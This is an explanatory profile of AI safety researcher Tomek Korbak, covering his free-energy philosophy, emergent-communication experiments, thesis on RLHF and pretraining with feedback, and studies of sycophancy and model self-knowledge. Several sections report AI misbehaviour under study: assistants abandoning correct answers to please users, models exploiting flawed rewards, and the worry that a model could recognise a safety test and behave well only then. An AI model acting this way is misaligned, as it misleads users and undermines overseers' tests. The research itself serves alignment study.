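# Tomek Korbak: from cognitive science in Warsaw to AI safety research

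## From cognitive science in Warsaw to language models at Sussex

Tomasz (Tomek) Korbak is a Polish researcher in AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of his work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He has studied how to train them to behave as people want, and how to detect when that training has failed. He came to the subject from philosophy and cognitive science, the study of the mind that draws on psychology, neuroscience and computing.

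In a short biography for a research mentoring programme, MATS's *Tomek Korbak*, he lists his main posts without dates. His papers, his thesis and the press supply some of them:

- University of Warsaw and Polish Academy of Sciences: both addresses appear on his papers of 2019, and the university's again in 2020.
- University of Sussex, doctoral student: by 2021. He signed the declaration in his thesis on 18 September 2023.
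- New York University, visiting researcher: in 2022.
- FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research: joint papers from August 2022 to June 2023.
- Anthropic, the company that makes Claude: after Sussex, no date given.
- UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI: no date given.
- OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: until autumn 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) carried the news of his dismissal on 2 October.

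### A student grant and a philosophical argument

According to a biographical note circulating under his name, Korbak studied cognitive science, philosophy and physics at the University of Warsaw. His early papers confirm the university but not the degrees.

Poland's Ministry of Science and Higher Education gave Korbak a Diamond Grant, which pays for research projects by outstanding students. Marcin Miłkowski's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the grant as project DI2015 010945, lasting four years and worth around 170,000 złoty, with Miłkowski as scientific supervisor. Judging by the project number, the grant came from the programme's 2015 edition, whose list of winners, *Diamentowy Grant 2015* (2015), is dated 1 July 2015. The amount was close to the previous edition's average of roughly 174,000 złoty. In that edition, the ministry divided 15 million złoty among 86 projects, according to Science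 in Poland's *PLN 15 million for young researchers in the Diamond Grant programme*. Korbak acknowledged the grant in two publications of 2019, a philosophy article and a machine-learning experiment.

The philosophy article starts from a disagreement about what a mind is. Computationalists hold that thinking is information processing. Enactivists hold that a mind arises from a living body maintaining itself in its environment, and many of them reject appeals to information processing or inner representations. In *Computational enactivism under the free energy principle*, Korbak (2019) argued that the two views are compatible if one accepts the free energy principle.

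That theory, the free energy principle, comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It assumes that a living thing has a generative model, roughly a set of expectations about what its senses will register and why. The less probable a sensation is under the model, the more surprising it is, and an organism that keeps encountering surprising sensations will not survive for long. Exact surprise is too hard to compute, so the theory uses free energy instead, which is the model's complexity minus its accuracy and is never lower than surprise. Reducing free energy therefore limits how large surprise can be. An organism can do this by revising its expectations or by acting to make the world fit them.

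Korbak argues that the free energy principle supports both computationalism and enactivism. Minimising free energy is an approximate form of Bayesian inference, the procedure for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Statistical inference is a kind of computation, so if the principle is true, cognition is computation, as computationalists claim. But this computation also keeps the organism distinct from its environment, with which it interacts only through its senses and actions, and this was the enactivists' original concern. Korbak also thinks each side needs the other, since the organism performs these computations because it has to maintain itself.

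His worked example is a pea plant. Salt disrupts a pea's metabolism, and its roots grow towards less salty soil. In the theory's terms, the plant's body encodes a strong expectation of salt-free soil. Growing is an action that samples new sensations. The plant compares the salt it meets with the expectation, and the mismatch steers further growth. Plants have no neurons, and Korbak admits that nobody knows how one would carry such a model. His argument requires only that the process count as computation, regardless of what physically carries it out.

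The most relevant opponents here accept the free energy principle but deny that it has anything to do with computing. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued this using the example of two pendulum clocks that hang from one beam and synchronize through its tiny movements. Each clock could be described as inferring the state of the other, but this would add nothing to the equations of motion. They see no reason to treat organisms differently.

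Korbak replied that the clocks are too simple to be a fair test. For a complicated system, a computational description provides information that the equations alone don't, such as which calculations could finish in a reasonable time and how much energy they would use. It also provides a standard of correct inference, and psychiatrists already use departures from that standard to model illness. He conceded that one could add all this to the equations by hand, but called that "a Pyrrhic victory". He also accepted that his claim should probably cover only systems that choose among possible futures, which excludes the pendulums.

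Another objection was that computation requires meaning, and that the simplest minds have none. Korbak drew on the account of his supervisor, Miłkowski, in which a mechanism can compute without representing anything. Even if computation did require meaning, Korbak thought the requirement was easy to meet. He adopted the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that the meaning of a signal is the change it makes to the probabilities of what the receiver does next.

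The argument is conditional, since Korbak said he was not defending the free energy principle itself. Its weakest step is from "we can describe this as inference" to "this is inference". Korbak supports this step by arguing that the computational description guides research well, and that the simplest explanation for this is that the description is true. That gives readers who regard such descriptions as useful fictions little reason to change their minds. Enactivists were not persuaded either. *Laying down a forking path* (2022) quoted his claim that the free energy principle "subsumes" autopoiesis, the idea of life as self-production from which enactivism grew. It traced such claims partly to misreadings of enactive concepts, and concluded that the two theories are in tension.

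### Neural networks that settle on a code

Korbak also based his experimental work on Skyrms's senders and receivers. He worked with Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi of the Human Interactivity and Language Lab at the University of Warsaw and Piotr Miłoś of the Polish Academy of Sciences' Institute of Mathematics on emergent communication. In this field, researchers train neural networks on a game that the networks can win only by exchanging signals. The researchers supply no language and study the signalling code that the networks develop during training.

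The networks' code often lacks a clear structure. Suppose they have to communicate about coloured shapes. A compositional code has one symbol for each colour and one for each shape, so the messages for "blue box" and "blue sphere" share the symbol for blue. A code without this structure gives every object an arbitrary label. Both codes work equally well for familiar objects, but only the compositional one extends to a magenta cylinder the networks have never encountered, as long as they have encountered other magenta objects and other cylinders.

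In *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer* (2019), Korbak, Kuciński and colleagues tried to get such a code to emerge without building it into the networks. They took the idea from research on child development, in which children learn to combine words after long practice with simpler language games. A sender network received a picture of an object in one of five colours and one of five shapes, and produced two symbols chosen from ten. A receiver network then had to predict the object's colour and shape from those symbols.

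Before that game, the receiver played two easier ones. In one, a sender transmitted a single symbol and the receiver had to get only the colour right. In the other, a second sender did the same for shape. A random symbol filled the unused place in each message, a different place in each game, so the receiver learned to look for colour in one position and shape in the other. The researchers then discarded both senders and trained a new one with the same receiver on the full task. The new sender's easiest way to succeed was to use the code the receiver already understood.

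They compared this with the same networks trained without the easy games, and with an older method, the obverter, in which a sender picks the message that it would itself decode best. All the trained pairs got practically every familiar object right, but they differed on combinations held back from training. The last column below shows how well distances between messages track distances between objects, where 1 is a perfect match.

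| Training method | Colour and shape both right, new combinations | Match between messages and objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained networks) | 4% | 0.13 |
| Full task only | 2% | 0.30 |
| Obverter | 24% | 0.55 |
| Easy games first | 48% | 0.85 |

These are averages over ten runs. One of the resulting codes is easy to read. A 1 in first place meant blue, an 8 in second place meant box, and a 9 in second place meant sphere, so a blue box was "1 8" and a blue sphere was "1 9". Two of the twenty-five objects broke the pattern. The magenta torus, for instance, got the same name as the magenta box.

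The easy games helped a great deal, but the pair still failed on about half of the new combinations. Korbak and colleagues concluded that training can supply the biases that compositional communication needs, without anyone designing them in. This is true of the networks but less so of the experiment as a whole, because the researchers had to assume beforehand that colour and shape were the two properties to train in separate games, as they acknowledge. The result shows that simple signals can develop into structured ones in a toy world, but not that children learn to communicate this way.

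In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020), Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi examined how to measure compositional structure. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues then argued on theoretical grounds, in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, that a compositional code requires built-in biases in both the training set-up and the data. They also proved that such a code can arise when the channel between sender and receiver is noisy. This fits the earlier experiment, where the structure came from the choice of games.

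### Sussex, and a change of subject

The paper on noise appeared in 2021 with Korbak's address at the University of Sussex. His supervisors there were Christopher Buckley and Anil Seth. Buckley, according to The Buckley Lab's *the research team*, is a professor of neural computation who trained in physics and took his doctorate in cognitive robotics. Seth is a neuroscientist who, in *About me*, gives his mission as advancing the science of consciousness. Their backgrounds seem a better fit for Korbak's article on the free energy principle than for work on language models. Buckley, Seth and two co-authors had written the mathematical review that the article cites for the equations.

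In the acknowledgements to his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) thanks the two of them for "space to be confused" and for trusting him to look for his own path, which led to language models.

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. It can generate text by predicting one piece after another. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to imitate a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Because people on the internet insult each other, repeat falsehoods and publish private details, a model that imitates them well will do the same.

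Developers therefore add finetuning, which is further training of a pretrained model to change how it behaves. One simple form is to train the model on examples of good answers. When Korbak wrote his thesis, the dominant method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people mark which of two responses they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to score any response. Developers then finetune the language model to produce responses that score well.

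If that last step trains the model for score alone, the model drifts towards repetitive or broken text, because the surest way to a high average score is to produce the highest-scoring response again and again. RLHF therefore normally includes a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before finetuning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced this measure of the difference between probability distributions.) A central question of his doctorate became why this penalty should be the right one.

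The remaining term is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Korbak mentions it only in passing in his thesis, as one of the abilities that appear when models get larger. It became central to his work at OpenAI.

Korbak learned much of this away from Sussex. During an internship at Naver Labs Europe, the research laboratory of a South Korean internet company, he worked with Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman. He calls the internship a pivotal moment in his development and says that they taught him the importance of mathematical rigour. He also says that half the material in his thesis dates from this period. He co-wrote two of the thesis's four papers with all three.

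At New York University, he was a visiting researcher with Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho. According to his FAR.AI profile, he worked there with Perez and Bowman on aligning language models with human preferences. The profile lists five joint papers. In the acknowledgements, Korbak calls Perez "the single most influential person in my research journey" and credits him with spending countless hours on his experiments, teaching him to write about them convincingly and pushing him towards research that matters for the challenges he expected humanity to face. Bowman and Cho appear without comment in the long list of collaborators, as does Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI later dismissed together with Korbak.

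By then he was part of the AI safety community as well as working on the subject. He thanks Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI for hosting him, and his funders include Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support work on AI risk.

### What carried over

Korbak kept some of the Bayesian thinking from Warsaw when he moved to language models. In the 2019 article he wrote that any problem of choosing actions can be restated as a problem of inference, by treating what an agent wants as something it expects. Three years later, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made a closely related argument about language models. They treat the pretrained model as the starting beliefs, the reward as evidence, and RLHF with a KL penalty as an approximate way of updating those beliefs on that evidence.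 They also name active inference, the modelling framework built on the free energy principle, as a more general relative of their approach. According to the thesis, Korbak had the initial idea and sketched the central proof, while Perez and Buckley helped with the framing.

The match is loose. In the 2019 article an organism's preferences are part of its prior expectations, whereas in the 2022 paper the prior is the unmodified model and the preferences come in as evidence. The later paper cites Friston and Buckley on active inference, not Korbak's own article. Treating control as inference was also already familiar in machine learning, so he could have met the idea there rather than in philosophy. The texts show that he knew this family of ideas well before Sussex and used it again afterwards, but they don't show that the earlier work led to the later work.

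The influences on Korbak's work on emergent codes were more practical. He thanks Rączaszek-Leonardi for showing him the value of "open, slow and kind science", Miłkowski for teaching him to express his thoughts clearly, and Miłoś for patiently guiding him through his first serious experiments.

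## His doctoral work on training models with human preferences

In his thesis, Korbak extends the Bayesian view of RLHF to alignment in general. He argues that aligning a language model means conditioning it on evidence about human preferences. RLHF is one way of doing this, and Korbak worked on several others. He uses "human preferences" to mean the preferences of whoever designs the system, and he sets aside the question of whose preferences should count.

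### What the KL penalty does

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, π(x) the same probability after finetuning, and r(x) the reward for x. Without a KL penalty for diverging from p₀, the π with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even if r captured human preferences perfectly, though nobody would want a model that could write only one text.

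With the penalty, training maximises:

expected r(x) − β · KL(π, p₀)

Here KL(π, p₀) is the average of log(π(x)/p₀(x)) over the outputs that π produces, and β sets the price of moving away from the original model. Now define a new distribution:

p∗(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(p∗(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z. If we put that into the objective, the p₀ terms cancel and leave:

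β log Z − β · KL(π, p∗)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is p∗.

This has the form of a Bayesian update, with p₀ as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the weight of the evidence. In Korbak's example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, p∗ is then the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

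Suppose a model has only three possible outputs:

| Output | Original probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

For β = 1, the exponentials multiply the original probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing by Z = 1.98 makes the results sum to 1. Halving β squares those multipliers, so C gets most of the probability, and it would get all of it without the penalty.

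Korbak notes that reinforcement learning without the penalty ruins the model, while methods that approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. He infers that RLHF succeeds because it approaches a good target, and asks whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for this problem.

Nobody seems to dispute the proof, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces it as a known result. But it concerns the ideal end point of training, and real training may stop well short of that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the equivalence, yet reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak distinguishes his claim that RLHF amounts to conditioning in the limit from the stronger hypothesis that models trained with RLHF in practice behave like conditioned ones.

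### Choosing the target directly

If RLHF approaches a target distribution, one could also write down the target first and train towards it. This is distribution matching, the subject of Korbak's work with the Naver researchers. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) showed that RLHF is the special case in which the target is p∗, which the developer chooses only indirectly, through the reward and β. All four authors decided the project's direction together, and Korbak ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

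Choosing the target distribution directly allows other targets. To forbid output A in the example above, one sets its probability to zero and rescales the others, which gives B a probability of 0.67 and C 0.33. The target can also include a requirement that no single text can satisfy, such as that half of all generated biographies mention a woman. A reward that scores texts one at a time can't easily express this, because whether another biography of a man is desirable depends on the other biographies.

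The training method, which others had developed, samples outputs from the model and compares each one's probability under the target with its current probability. It gives more weight to outputs that the model produces too rarely. The resulting updates are noisy, so the Naver group borrowed a technique from reinforcement learning and subtracted a constant, called a baseline, from each output's weight. In one test they trained a small model, GPT-2, to use the word "amazing", which originally appeared in about one text in 10,000. With small batches, the improved method got the word into half of the texts after a million samples, a level the older version never reached.

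Korbak then proposed extending the method to tasks with an input, such as translation. In one experiment, a small model called T5 had to translate English sentences from the European Parliament into French, writing numbers as digits ("2" rather than "deux"). At first it used digits 0.6% of the time. Distribution matching raised this to 70% with almost no loss of translation quality. With plain reinforcement learning, the model took a shortcut, adding all the digits at the end of each sentence, and quality collapsed. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept the model so close to the original that it hardly learned the rule.

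This is good evidence that distribution matching can teach a model one habit without damaging its other abilities. It is weaker evidence against RLHF. If compliant translations earn a reward of 1 and all others 0, p∗ approaches the distribution-matching target as β shrinks. The penalised method therefore had a suitable target but failed to reach it in training, and better tuning might have helped.

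Korbak also worked with Jérémy Scheurer, Angelica Chen and others on learning from written feedback. A person comments on an output, a model revises it using the comment, and developers finetune on the good revisions. A person can explain in a comment what is wrong, whereas choosing between two answers only ranks them. In his thesis, Korbak counts this method as conditioning too, on a target that several models and people produce together.

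### Preferences from the start of training

All these methods correct a model that has already learned to imitate internet text. Perez had the idea of using preferences during pretraining. Korbak turned the idea into an experiment, wrote the code, ran most of the training with help from Kejian Shi, and wrote the paper.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues studied three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding revealing personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. They used software instead of human judges: a classifier of offensive comments, a detector of personal data and a style checker. Each model had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and trained on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text came from either 1.95 million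 documents in the Pile, a public collection, or 1.5 million Python files.

They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

- **Filtering** drops the documents with the worst scores and repeats the others to make up the amount.
- **Conditional training** keeps everything but labels each sentence or line of code as good or bad.
- **Unlikelihood training** imitates the good passages and lowers the probability of the words in bad ones.
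- **Reward-weighted regression** imitates everything but gives more weight to passages with higher scores.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** bases those weights on how far a passage exceeds the score the model predicted for it.

Conditional training performed best overall. It puts one marker before each passage that scores above a threshold and another before the rest, so the model learns what kind of text follows each. To generate text, the user starts with the marker for high-scoring text. The model can therefore learn facts and grammar from an abusive forum post without imitating the abuse later.

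Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Outside programming, the model also kept its general abilities. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as well on language-understanding tasks after finetuning for them. On a test of whether code worked, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining. Filtering was competitive and gave the best code style, but on personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method. The two regression methods did poorly, and unlikelihood training worked well only on toxicity.

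The researchers also had another language model write prompts to elicit bad output and refine them over ten rounds. Conditional training still beat ordinary pretraining by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. It made models more resistant to these prompts but did not make them safe, since every model got worse with each round and none levelled off.

The most important comparison was with finetuning, in which models had ordinary pretraining on the first 50% or 90% of the data and feedback only on the rest. On personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered the second half of the data and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. After ten rounds of hostile prompts, the model trained with feedback throughout did only as badly as a finetuned model did after one. The test gave finetuning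 an advantage, since in practice it often uses under 2% of the training data.

The experiment left out RLHF because the team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and got worse results than with simpler finetuning. It therefore shows that feedback throughout pretraining works better than similar feedback added late, but it doesn't show that this approach beats RLHF done well. The same software labelled the training text and graded the results, so a model could score better by learning the software's blind spots.

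### Objections and replies

Most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its inventors derived it from the same formula for p∗. The success of these methods is compatible with Korbak's theory, which covers both, but it counts more against his practical advice to change pretraining.

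But Korbak never proposed replacing RLHF. He compares alignment methods to the layers of a wedding cake, in which the result of each stage becomes the prior for the next. Pretraining with feedback would give RLHF a better starting point. He also sees the prior as a safeguard, because nobody can be sure of having the right reward function and models find unexpected ways to exploit a wrong one. For instance, rewards learned from people's judgements can encourage sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Staying close to human writing should make a model's behaviour easier to understand. How much this protects depends on β. In the example above, halving β made the least likely output the dominant one.

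Another objection is that scoring the whole pretraining corpus takes too much computing power. Korbak and colleagues reply that the scoring model can be much smaller than the model being trained, and that Google got good results on toxicity for PaLM 2 by labelling only a fraction of the data. That answers the objection, though finding a scorer may be harder. Software can spot insults and phone numbers, but it is less obvious what could score a web page for honesty.

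The models were also tiny, even for 2023. Korbak and colleagues noted that scores kept improving throughout training, and took this as a sign that more data would help. This is weak evidence about larger models, because they tested only one size.

The hardest case for the theory is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which is now common at the leading laboratories. Conditioning suggests that training selects from what a model could already do, but this kind of training may add new skills. Researchers have tested this by counting the problems a model can solve in many attempts and by checking its intermediate steps. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites work that checked intermediate steps and reported expanded reasoning abilities.

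Such a finding would not refute the formula, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. But if a correct proof starts at one in a trillion, the reward has to raise its odds about a trillionfold. Calling the result an update of the original model is then accurate but explains little about how training found the proof. Korbak does not address this objection in his thesis, though he says researchers poorly understand what different training algorithms encourage, including potentially dangerous abilities such as acting as an agent.

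He is frank about the limits of his methods, calling them "far from being satisfactory solutions to the alignment problem, even for current LMs". Besides better algorithms, he lists three open problems:

- **Disagreement.** A single reward may not capture what different people want. In two RLHF projects that he cites, hired annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.
- **Oversight.** People will struggle to judge models that are more capable than they are. Having other models help is a promising idea, but it needs more testing.
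- **Honesty.** RLHF scores one answer at a time, so nothing in it directly rewards a model for being right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure.

### Which text to remove, label or add

Later experiments used larger models to test the idea of shaping pretraining data. At the UK AI Security Institute, Korbak contributed to one of them, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), as one of five co-authors who gave technical, logistical and writing support. *Deep Ignorance* studied models that anyone can download and modify. Safety finetuning protects these models poorly because users can undo it with a little more finetuning.

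The researchers removed biology text that could help someone make weapons from the training data. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of those to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, which supports Korbak's reply about cost. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by finetuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much finetuning as models with only later safeguards, and lost no measurable ability in other subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, and the tests measured harmless related knowledge rather than the ability to build a weapon.

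This success seems to conflict with the 2023 paper, in which Korbak and colleagues advised against filtering. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, they suggest, and a model may have to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. The 2023 results fit this hypothesis only partly, since filtering did make those small models much less toxic.

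Later work has also used labelling. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method similar to conditional training, in which developers insert a warning marker throughout unsafe passages. When the model generates text, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the marker likely. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this method on models with 1.7 billion parameters, together with rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals. Steering by the marker worked best when the labels were present from the start of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were often those for which these measures began only after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Before instruction training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

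Developers can also add good examples to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with extra documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up around 1% of the training data. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of written scenarios. The share of unsafe choices fell from 45% to 9%, whereas filtering out most discussion of AI only reduced it to 31%. Much of the benefit survived later finetuning, though the models scored two to four percentage points lower on general tests.

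Timing mattered less than Korbak's 2023 results would suggest. After finetuning, models that had seen the extra documents throughout pretraining chose the unsafe action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the last 1% of training. This means the approach needs much less compute, but it also weakens the case for adding the documents from the start. Tice and colleagues did not test whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting safely.

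Some developers now filter pretraining data and then train for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, followed by safety finetuning that includes reinforcement learning.

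## Honesty, self-knowledge and safety cases at Anthropic and the UK institute

Honesty and oversight were two of the open problems in Korbak's thesis, and he worked on both in his next two jobs. His MATS biography describes the Anthropic job as "honesty post-training", which means training a model to be honest after pretraining. At the UK institute he worked on safety cases and on AI control, which seeks to prevent serious harm even from an AI system that is trying to cause it.

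The affiliations on Korbak's papers show roughly when he moved. Two papers from September 2023 list him at Sussex. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), from October 2023, lists him at Anthropic, though a footnote says he did the work at Sussex and FAR.AI. By November 2024 he was at the UK AI Safety Institute, his affiliation on *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The institute dates from November 2023, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, and was later renamed the AI Security Institute. In a forum profile, Korbak gave his title there as senior research scientist.

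### Why models agree with people who are wrong

RLHF can encourage sycophancy because people may rate an answer highly for agreeing with them, even when it is wrong. Earlier researchers had shown sycophancy mainly in artificial tests where users stated an opinion while introducing themselves. Sharma and colleagues gave more ordinary requests to five assistants from 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

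- The assistants commented on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. They were kinder if the user claimed to like it and harsher if the user claimed to dislike it.
- After an answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- The user suggested a wrong answer while stressing how unsure they were. This cut accuracy by up to 27%.
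- The user asked about a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

Korbak ran the project's first experiments and the "Are you sure?" analysis. In that analysis, the assistants backed down when a user questioned their answers without offering an argument, even if they had stated high confidence. A user's doubt can be a good reason to think again, and the researchers say that how much an assistant should defer is a nuanced question.

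To find out whether human judgements were to blame, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A simple statistical model then predicted people's choices from those labels. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

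A second test used 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Paid raters also usually chose the explained correction, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes reflect the difficulty of spotting a well-written falsehood rather than a liking for flattery.

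The link between sycophancy and training was weaker. Two kinds of sycophancy decreased when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, later tested 13 versions of open models from different points in training. Versions that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training showed this habit. This supports the suspicion that developers train the habit in. However, the further training began with imitating example answers, before preferences were used, so preference judgements are unlikely to be the only cause. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy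 Claims about Language Models*, point out that researchers in this field have not studied how people perceive the answers. Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between answers, but did not ask whether users found them sycophantic.

### What models pick up about themselves

In these years Korbak also worked with Owain Evans, then at Oxford, whose group studies what models can correctly state or predict about their own situation and behaviour. One worry behind this research is that a model could recognise a safety test and behave well only during it.

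A model might recognise a test because it has read about it. In *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the group finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary English question, without mentioning German. Repeating one description hundreds of times taught the model almost nothing. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it answered as the described chatbot would 17% of the time across seven chatbots, compared with 2% before finetuning. When the question named only Pangolin's maker, so that the model had to connect two documents, the best score was 9%. Scores rose with model size.

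Language models can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then supplied the name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but supplied the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. Korbak helped with figures and gave feedback on the writing and code. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the problem by also training on reversed text.

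Both papers concern facts that someone wrote down. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can also report facts about itself that are not in its training data, an ability they called introspection. Korbak built the first version of the experiments on Llama, Meta's family of open models, and tested the trained models on other measures of self-knowledge.

The researchers gave a model a prompt, recorded its answer, and separately asked it what the second letter of its answer would be if it received that prompt. Other questions asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The model had to reply without a chain of thought. Without further training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore finetuned each model on 30,000 examples of its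 own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that were not in those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That improvement could have come from learning general patterns in the examples. So they also finetuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were all that mattered, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself.

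| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

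Two further results are harder to explain by patterns in the training examples. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Ideally, it would predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answers. Even so, training Llama to predict its own answers cut its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 in an animal-naming task, while a model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although they had not retrained it to predict itself.

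Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the second letter of that answer. This would explain why the method failed for long outputs, where models could not predict the main character of a story or the tone of a film review they would write.

The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to "Are you sure?" and similar pressure 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Training on these questions did not consistently improve results on broader tests of self-knowledge. The researchers admit that the tasks on which the models succeeded have no practical use, because one can run the prompt and look at the answer.

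### Does this count as introspection?

One rival explanation is similarity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model predicts itself no better than this pattern would suggest. The dispute is partly about words, because if a model predicts itself by doing what it would have done anyway, its whole advantage comes from being identical to its target.

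In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method available to an outsider with the same computing power or less. They asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of other models.

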